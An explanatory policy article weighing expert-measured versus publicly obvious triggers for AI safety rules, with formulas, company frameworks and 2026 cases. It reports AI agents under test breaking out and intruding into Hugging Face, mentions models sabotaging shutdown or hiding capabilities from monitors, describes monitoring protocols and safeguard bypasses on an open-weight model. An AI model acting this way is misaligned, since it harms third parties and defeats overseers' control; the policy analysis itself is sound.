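# When should AI safety rules take effect: on expert measurement of a dangerous capability, or once the danger is obvious to the public?

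## Policy triggers and the two ways of recognising a danger

A policy trigger is a condition that, once met, brings a rule or safeguard into force. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety rules use two broad kinds of trigger. Some rules take effect when specialists measure a dangerous ability in an AI system, and others only once harm or imminent danger is plain to officials and the public.

There was an example of each in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had not attacked anyone, and the company acted on its own tests and expert assessments.

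Two weeks earlier, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that, only days before, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their statement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors called the danger "no longer theoretical". The Secretary could use the power only after finding that a "covered incident has occurred"; a test result would not be enough.

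The sponsors were already working on the bill when Hugging Face made the break-in public. Their draft is date-stamped 13 July, three days before the disclosure, so the break-in alone does not explain the bill. The sponsors did use it as their argument, and it may have brought them an audience.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. Testers look for it with a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do. For Astra, OpenAI combined benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) with expert judgement. Such results are of little use in deciding when a rule applies until someone sets a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in December 2023, has a hacking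 threshold called Critical. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Tying safeguards to a threshold in this way is called an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place.

Expert recognition is a finding by qualified assessors, from tests or data, that a danger exists or that they cannot rule it out. The second kind of finding matters because it can let precautions begin before the danger is confirmed. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, which let precautions begin. About three and a half weeks later, it said Astra had crossed the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

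Public recognition means that non-specialists, including most politicians, accept that a danger is real without relying on a technical report. It is awkward to write into law because nobody can name the day it begins, so drafters use stand-ins, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Often there is no written trigger, and legislators start drafting only once their voters are worried.

### From the capability to a working safeguard

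Between a dangerous capability and a safeguard that contains it lies a chain of events:

1. The capability exists. Nobody may know it yet, the developer included.
2. Somebody measures it.
3. The developer discloses the result to people outside the company.
4. Officials believe the result.
5. The public sees the danger for itself.
6. A rule binds somebody to act.
7. The safeguards work, in practice as well as on paper.

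The steps need not come in this order, and a disaster can make the public aware of a danger before anyone has measured it. The recognition lag is the time from when the danger arises to when the decision-maker accepts that it exists. The response lag is the time from that acceptance until safeguards work. The point at which the first lag ends and the second begins depends on who the decision-maker is.

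Under an expert trigger, a rule takes effect when experts measure a dangerous capability. When the rule is a company's own framework, the people who hold the results also decide how to respond, so they can act before officials or the public know. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and announced its restrictions the next day. It released the model on 3 September, four weeks after the finding, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly strengthened protections against harmful hacking. A statute with the same trigger would probably be slower, because a regulator would first have to obtain the result and then trust it.

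Specialists can have data that point to a danger without recognising the danger. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, and the break-in at Hugging Face came about two weeks later.

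Under a public trigger, the process starts much later. The intrusion happened on the weekend of 11 July. The technology site Tom's Hardware dates Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July and OpenAI's account naming its own models to 21 July, so for the first ten days the public did not know that OpenAI's models were involved. In early September, Sabin (2026) wrote in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that Washington had been slow to respond and that other AI bills had gained little traction. The newest bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year from enactment to write standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations.

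California moved sooner, with Governor Gavin Newsom ordering state agencies on 18 September to recommend new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement from a bill he vetoed in 2024. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributed his change of mind to growing public alarm. The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power was still a proposal at that point, 130 days after 11 July.

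Comparing four weeks with more than four months makes the expert trigger look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI only had to restrain itself, under a policy it wrote and can rewrite, while a state law has to bind every developer it covers, including those that object.

Officials can also trigger restrictions themselves, ahead of public opinion. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration cited security concerns, Fortune (2026) reported. The department could act almost immediately because it used existing export law. But that law was poorly suited to the task. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as Tom's Hardware explained, so it suspended access for all customers until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Lieu's office later called this use of export law awkward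 and cited it as a reason to create a purpose-built power.

### Legible and illegible problems

Much of the recognition lag comes from the difficulty of conveying specialists' findings to people who can act on them. A danger is legible if people without specialist knowledge can understand it and find it convincing. A report that a model hacked a company is much more legible than a score on a test of exploit-writing, even when both point to the same danger.

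Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, based an argument on this difference in November 2025. In Dai's account, some safety problems are obvious or understandable to company leaders and government policymakers, who are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while those problems look unsolved. Other problems are illegible, meaning that they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy a system with these problems unsolved because they do not know about them. Dai granted that the difference is one of degree.

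He concluded that if legible problems are what holds deployment back, solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Work on legible problems could then have little value or even do harm, while making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. One reader suggested gradual disempowerment as an example of an illegible problem. This is the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. It is hard to write a trigger for, because it might never produce a specific incident that a rule could use. The older argument that advanced AI will come without a fire alarm, a signal that everybody accepts as the moment to act, starts from a similar worry.

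Several replies disputed the premise that leaders hold back when they can see a problem. One commenter thought that leaders shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic, unsolved safety problems would deploy anyway, because their competitors would. On this view, the obstacle is leaders' tolerance for risk, which a better explanation of the danger would not change. Another commenter pointed to July 2025, when the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". That example is weaker than it looks, because offensive posts are far from evidence of catastrophe, and officials could find them repellent without thinking them dangerous.

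The events of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. OpenAI slowed down over a danger it could see, much as Dai would predict. But it released the model within a month, after confirming the Critical rating. Whether it waited for a solution or deployed regardless depends on how good the new protections are. By September many people in Washington could see the danger, but the federal government still did not want binding rules. Kuang reported that President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

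The disagreement affects how a rule should be drafted. If the main obstacle is that the danger is hard for the public to see, an expert trigger helps a great deal, because the rule can take effect before anyone has persuaded them. But if the main obstacle is willingness to take risks, recognition by experts or the public may change nothing, and the rule's effect depends on whether it lets those responsible for applying it choose not to act.

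### Who recognises the danger, what counts as evidence, and whether anyone must act

Arguments over "early" and "late" triggers tend to treat these three matters as one. Experts investigate accidents as well as abilities, and their findings do not always trigger an automatic response. The public can also take fright at an ability that has hurt nobody. In September 2026, a researcher caused a panic by resigning from Anthropic with a warning that the technology could "kill all humans".

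A demonstrated capability, a near miss or actual harm can trigger a rule. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) would choose the trigger according to the policy's subject. They want safety and security measures to follow demonstrated capability, because a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. They think policies on jobs and retraining can wait until effects show up in the labour market, provided that governments build the programmes beforehand. They also caution that a model's success in a test may not shift the balance between attackers and defenders if practical barriers hinder the attackers.

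Real cases take some care to classify. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) treats the release as plausible harm that has not yet happened. The *AI Kill Switch Act* covers incidents both with and without victims. They include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, as well as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding a capability from a monitoring system. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is the deliberate search for a system's flaws). The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so a repeat of it would apparently not trigger the emergency power, as Tom's Hardware observed.

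The table sorts four real decisions by who recognised the danger and on what evidence. Near misses and harm share a column because both are events, unlike test results.

| | Evidence of what a model can do | Evidence from a near miss or harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialists judge** | OpenAI restricts work on Astra because it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability (August 2026) | OpenAI's on-call staff trace suspicious activity to AI agents and let the evaluation continue (June 2026) |
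| **Officials or the public judge** | The US Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over security concerns (June 2026) | Governor Newsom orders recommendations on a kill switch after break-ins alarm the public (September 2026) |

The Commerce decision is the weakest example of public recognition. It shows only that officials were convinced, and they may have relied on technical advice to reach that view.

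The table does not show whether the decision-maker had a choice. OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). People still had to judge the test results, but the company had decided the consequence in advance. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, by contrast, the Secretary "may order" a proportionate response but does not have to, even after an incident with ten deaths. The bill is stricter about preparation. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring the largest developers to keep a working means of shutting their models down, whether or not an incident has occurred.

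Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute their meaning when the time comes, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy much. They instead propose triggers for reviewing assumptions, for instance once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves. Their objection about foresight is serious and applies to any rule with a numerical threshold. The ignored milestones support their advice less strongly, since governments had mostly not committed to act on them and so had the discretion to let them pass without a response.

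## Working out how early a trigger must fire

A numerical threshold has to be lower than the level of ability it guards against, because AI systems keep improving while people test them, argue over the results and build safeguards. A drafter can calculate how far below that level to set it from three durations, measured here in months: the ability's doubling time (D), the recognition lag (R) and the response lag (S).

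### The warning-time formula

Let L be the level at which an ability becomes dangerous, and T the threshold in the rule. After a model reaches T, R + S months go by before safeguards work. In that time the ability doubles (R + S)/D times, so it climbs to T × 2^((R+S)/D). The safeguards are ready in time only if this is no higher than L. The highest safe threshold is therefore:

T = L / 2^((R+S)/D)

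With an early trigger, R runs from the day a model crosses the threshold, since the danger itself does not exist yet.

Suppose, for illustration, that ability doubles every four months, recognition takes one month and the response takes six. Over those seven months, ability would double 1.75 times, growing by a factor of about 3.4, so the threshold would have to be about 30 per cent of the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were hacking tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, the rule would have to fire at tasks that take about 12 hours.

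Suppose instead that ability has already reached the dangerous level, and the rule takes effect only after events convince officials of the danger. If officials take eight months to recognize it and safeguards take another six to put in place, again as an illustration, ability doubles 3.5 times in those 14 months. By the time the safeguards work, AI can complete tasks about 11 times as long as it could at the dangerous level, though the harm need not be 11 times as great.

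Shorter lags allow a higher threshold. If the developer in the first illustration had built its safeguards in advance and could switch them on in one month, the threshold could rise to 71 per cent of the dangerous level, and far fewer harmless models would cross it. A one-month recognition lag is hard to achieve, however. A developer that tests every three months may not run a test until three months after a model crosses the threshold, and the testing itself takes time.

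### Current doubling times

Much of the evidence on growth uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. On its original set of tasks, mostly in software, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

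Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the method to hacking tasks, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate was eight months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024. A separate hacking study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder covered, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

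The table puts these figures into the two illustrations, leaving the lags as they were.

| Growth estimate | Doubling time (months) | Highest safe threshold, with a 7-month lag | Ability when safeguards work, if a 14-month lag starts at the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 4.0 | 30% of dangerous level | 11 times dangerous level |
| Software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 | 31% | 10 times |
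| Hacking tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 | 36% | 8 times |
| Hacking tasks since 2024, Lyptus Research | 5.7 | 43% | 5.5 times |
| Software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7.0 | 50% | 4 times |
| Hacking tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8.0 | 55% | 3.4 times |

AISI's revision alone lowered the safe threshold from 55 to 36 per cent in three months. A statute that fixed the threshold at the November figure would have been out of date by spring. It would be safer to write the formula into the rule and have the regulator update the doubling time.

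The doubling time is probably the most reliable number in the calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error would shift the 31 per cent threshold to between 28 and 35 per cent. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference in speed between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of growth. A drafter can therefore be fairly confident of the ratio between the threshold and the dangerous level, but much less confident of where either falls on the scale.

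Testers' token budgets matter at least as much. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) instead of two million, its horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This 3.4-fold increase is as large as the whole safety margin in the first illustration. The rule therefore has to state the budget, because a model that appears to be just reaching the threshold on a small budget could already be at the dangerous level for an attacker who uses a larger one.

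### Steady growth and sudden jumps

The formula assumes smooth exponential growth. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the results for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the formula is more reliable for these longer tasks, which probably include most of the dangerous ones.

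Companies release models one at a time, and some releases are well above the trend. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown about 1.5 times over that period, but it grew 2.4 times. AISI found that two models announced in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also substantially exceeded its hacking trend, and it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

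A drafter can allow for jumps above trend by also dividing the threshold by the largest jump the rule is meant to withstand. Opus 4.6 was at about 1.6 times the four-month trend, which would lower the 30 per cent threshold to 19 per cent. The size of that jump is itself a guess, though, because Cotra gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the true step could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

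No margin is large enough if one release can go from below the threshold to beyond the dangerous level. In that case, the rule has to forbid using a new model until testers have finished and the matching safeguards work. The response lag then delays the developer instead of exposing everyone else to the danger. The ban would have to cover use inside the company, and the tests would have to run in a secure environment, since the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The ban would also have to cover updates, because a later version of Mythos Preview did better on AISI's hacking tests than the version AISI first examined.

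### The open-weight clock

One company's safeguards contain a capability only until someone else offers it without them. Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download their parameters, after which the developer can no longer withdraw the model or enforce limits on its use. The time open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones therefore sets a second deadline, which a rule binding only one developer does not remove.

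In October 2026, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), who reported these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, warned that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It is less clear whether the gap is closing in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the lag on its index of overall ability growing from about three months in October 2025 to four in May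 2026.

Many responses take longer than six to seven months. In the illustration with a 14-month lag, anyone could download the dangerous ability seven or eight months before the safeguards worked. An early trigger does better, but even safeguards that are ready on the day the leading model becomes dangerous would contain the ability for only six or seven months.

Defenders can do a lot in those months. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got round its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but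 Epoch's own tests are consistent with their findings. GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped.

Wider defences, such as repairing software across hospitals and power companies, need a separate trigger. They don't have to be ready until the open-weight model arrives, so the lag, W, gives extra time to build them. If they take H months to build, the threshold for starting work is L / 2^((R+H−W)/D). With one month for recognition, 18 for the defences, a lag of 6.5 months and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, work would have to start at about 16 per cent of the dangerous level. The 18 months is illustrative, and large organisations may need longer.

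Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also take 18 months to start. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this delay the bill's biggest problem in *The strongest AI bills yet*, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If open models keep trailing closed ones by as much as they do now, a hacking ability that only the best closed models had on the day of enactment would be free to download 11 or 12 months before the main safeguards began. The delay would happen only once, because a regulator would already be operating when any model became dangerous after the start date. This is a reason to pass such a law before anyone needs it.

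### How likely the danger must be

The warning-time formula assumes that the ability is dangerous at L. Usually nobody is sure of this, so the drafter must also decide how likely the danger must be before a safeguard is worth imposing.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real and C the cost of acting needlessly. Let M be the net loss from failing to act on a real danger, which is the harm that action would have prevented minus the cost of the action. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, and that mistake costs M. Acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × C is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

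p > C / (C + M)

If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a needless safeguard, the safeguard is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. This is why "we cannot rule it out" can be enough reason to act. OpenAI attached no probability to its August finding about Astra, but at this ratio the restrictions would have been justified even if its experts had thought the danger only 5 per cent likely.

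Most of the argument in practice is over M, the harm from a missed danger. If M is 5, action needs a probability of 17 per cent, but if M is 500, 0.2 per cent is enough. Two people can therefore agree about a test result and still disagree about what to do. Someone who finds both figures equally believable should use the average, about 250, which gives 0.4 per cent. The high estimate almost entirely determines that average, and sceptics reasonably complain that anyone who imagines a big enough catastrophe can then justify any rule. Part of the answer is that extreme harms should usually be given a lower probability, p, as well. C, the harm from acting needlessly, needs the same treatment as M, since a long needless halt could delay medical research or give an advantage to a less careful rival. With M at 50 and C at 10, the required probability goes back up to 17 per cent.

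The required probability is also higher when safeguards only partly work. Suppose the total harm is 51 and the safeguards cost 1, so that perfect safeguards give the M of 50 used above. If they prevent only half the harm, the required probability doubles to about 4 per cent. If they prevent only a tenth, it is about 20 per cent. As equally able open-weight models become free to download, limits on one company prevent less and less of the harm, so a late rule may need stronger evidence than an early one would have.

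### When waiting is better

A decision-maker can also wait and learn more before choosing. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it can be large when regulation does harm that nobody can undo. Companies may abandon a line of research or move abroad. A licensing system may suit the large firms that already have licences, and they will then defend it long after it is needed.

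The comparison needs two more quantities. Let K be the extra loss if the danger is real and safeguards start late because of the wait. Let q be the chance that waiting settles whether the danger is real. If it settles nothing, suppose that the decision-maker acts anyway. Waiting then has the lower expected loss when:

p × K < q × (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected harm from delay, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose the danger is 10 per cent likely, unnecessary safeguards would cost 1, and there is an even chance of learning the truth while waiting. Waiting is then better only if K, the harm from delay, is below 4.5, which is less than a tenth of the 50 at stake. If somebody might publish an open-weight model with the ability during the wait, K could approach 50 and waiting would be the worse choice.

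Waiting is therefore better when a capability grows slowly, its harm is reversible and regulators can learn quickly. A capability that doubled every two years would reach only about one and a half times the dangerous level even after a 14-month lag. The RAND researchers' view that retraining programmes can wait for labour-market data fits these conditions fairly well, since governments can compensate people who lose their jobs and employment figures are published every month.

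*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, describes a dilemma about timing. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. AI provides some support for both halves of the dilemma. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so an early rule with a threshold of 20 hours on that scale would have depended on a measurement nobody could make properly. A late rule may come after thousands of people have downloaded a model, when no amount of money can recall it.

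Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct, which here suggests temporary restrictions with a review date. A restriction that lapses after a month unless new evidence supports it has a much smaller C than a permanent one, and it keeps open the option of learning more. It still has drawbacks. The Commerce Department's controls in June also cut off any customers who were using the two Anthropic models for defence.

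For hacking ability, the case for waiting is weak. Published doubling times are mostly around four to six months, open-weight models lag the leading closed models by hardly longer than that, and open weights can't be recalled once released. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If the same is true of hacking, a regulator who waits another six months for a clearer answer may also not get one.

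## Writing a trigger that fires on expert measurement

A drafter who doesn't want to wait for public alarm needs wording that turns a test result into an obligation. The usual form is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He had helped develop the idea in 2023, and by the time he wrote the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework of this kind.

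### The parts of an if-then commitment

In Karnofsky's example, the threat is that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make them. A drafter has to start with the threat because it determines which ability to look for. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. Karnofsky calls this ability a tripwire, while companies mostly call it a capability threshold.

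The next step is to design the test. The ideal experiment would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes cheaper substitutes. Participants can do laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless pathogen. A human expert can play the part of a future model to find out where advice helps most. Sets of questions are the cheapest substitute and made up most of the testing in 2024.

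The questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably can't do the task, and failure is good evidence of safety. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, because many models that can answer virology questions could not guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

The safeguards in the example require the developer to achieve two outcomes. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the parameters that would let them run it without restrictions. Because the safeguards are stated as outcomes, the developer can choose its methods, and a red team can check the first outcome by trying to get the advice.

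The last part is a delay in deploying the model, or even storing it, until the developer can provide the safeguards. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development once there were warning signs. He also wanted a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when the ability is near. That buffer is the gap between T and L in the warning-time formula.

He also saw a political advantage. People who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, since the sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing. But the agreement is easy to keep only while models stay below the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the developer has to accept a delay, which gives it a reason to rewrite the commitment.

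### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At the Critical level, it also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For Critical hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security.

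Under the simpler rule in the 2023 version, OpenAI scored each model after applying its mitigations and could not continue developing one that still scored Critical. The standard in the 2025 version is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This standard is arguably better, because a model trained to refuse can score low on a test even if a determined attacker could get past its refusals. But it is also harder for an outsider to check whether a model meets the new standard.

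OpenAI made other changes in 2025, some stricter and some looser. It made AI self-improvement its own category and began to require a written report on safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, on the grounds that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would first have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in hacking, one could match Astra in the spring of 2027 and give OpenAI grounds to use this clause.

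Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. In 2024 the policy committed Anthropic to pause deployment and development whenever the safeguards for a level were not ready. In May 2025, days before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals did not. It also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry, and added regular public risk reports. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a bit of a "script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI. Anthropic replied that its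 commitment to scaling safely had not changed.

Google DeepMind began with the loosest framework of the three. Its 2024 version named "critical capability levels" but let the company decide case by case which mitigations each one required. If mitigations were late, the company could pause work or "implement additional protocols". DeepMind has since tightened the framework. The February 2025 version recommended a security level for each threshold. The next version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed its own. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

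OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their commitments mostly by weakening the delay, which is the expensive part. This is roughly what one would expect when a company can rewrite its own promises while its competitors keep developing. It is also the best argument for a law that imposes the delay on every developer.

### "Shown" or "not ruled out"

A drafter can write the condition in two ways:

- *If tests show that a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place.*
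- *Unless tests show that a model cannot do X, safeguards Y must be in place.*

The wordings "shown" and "not ruled out" give the same result when the evidence is clear, but they differ when tests are weak, late or missing, which is common with a new ability. A developer that tests little is unlikely to trigger safeguards under "shown", but under "not ruled out" it has to test well to avoid them. "Not ruled out" also suits the cheap tests that most developers run, because those are much better at ruling abilities out than at confirming them.

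Anthropic first applied the "not ruled out" standard to ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could still rule out the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day under the older safeguards.

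The decision placed a fairly small burden on Anthropic. The new filters blocked a narrow range of weapons-related requests, so most customers would hardly have noticed them, and the main security measures made it harder to copy the model's weights out of the company. Anthropic had also prepared the safeguards in advance, so the response lag was close to zero. The case shows that a company will act on doubt when the burden is small, but it is much weaker evidence of what a company will do when the safeguard is a long halt.

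OpenAI has used the same standard. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach High hacking ability. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology too, because the model passed the warning level on three of four tests, though the company says further laboratory studies could change this conclusion.

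Two of those four tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Saturation is the main weakness of a "not ruled out" trigger, because developers can't use a saturated test to clear a model. The safeguards then stay on for every later model until somebody builds a harder test. That is tolerable if the safeguard is a filter on questions about pathogens, but it would be hard to defend for a ban on training.

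The standard of proof should therefore be higher for more burdensome safeguards, which need a more probable danger to justify them. The phrase "cannot rule out" sets no probability threshold, and read literally it covers almost anything. A statute should specify who has to be satisfied, after which tests, and how small the remaining probability must be. It should also keep the safeguard from continuing by default, for example by setting a date by which the assessors must confirm the danger, clear the model or justify an extension.

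### The Astra case

To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model has to build attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, said the threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed the threshold less than seventeen months after publishing that version of the framework.

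| Date in 2026 | Days since the finding | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 0 | OpenAI concludes overnight that it cannot rule out Critical ability |
| 7 August | 1 | It announces the finding and pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | 12 | It describes new monitoring and says it will revise the framework |
| 28 August | 22 | It restarts its large training run for future versions of Astra |
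| 1 September | 26 | It designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | 28 | It releases Astra with restricted hacking functions |

After the finding on 6 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the secure systems first.

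OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a "not ruled out" rule for decisions made within an hour. Drafters could copy it because it sets a deadline and specifies what happens if the evidence is still unclear.

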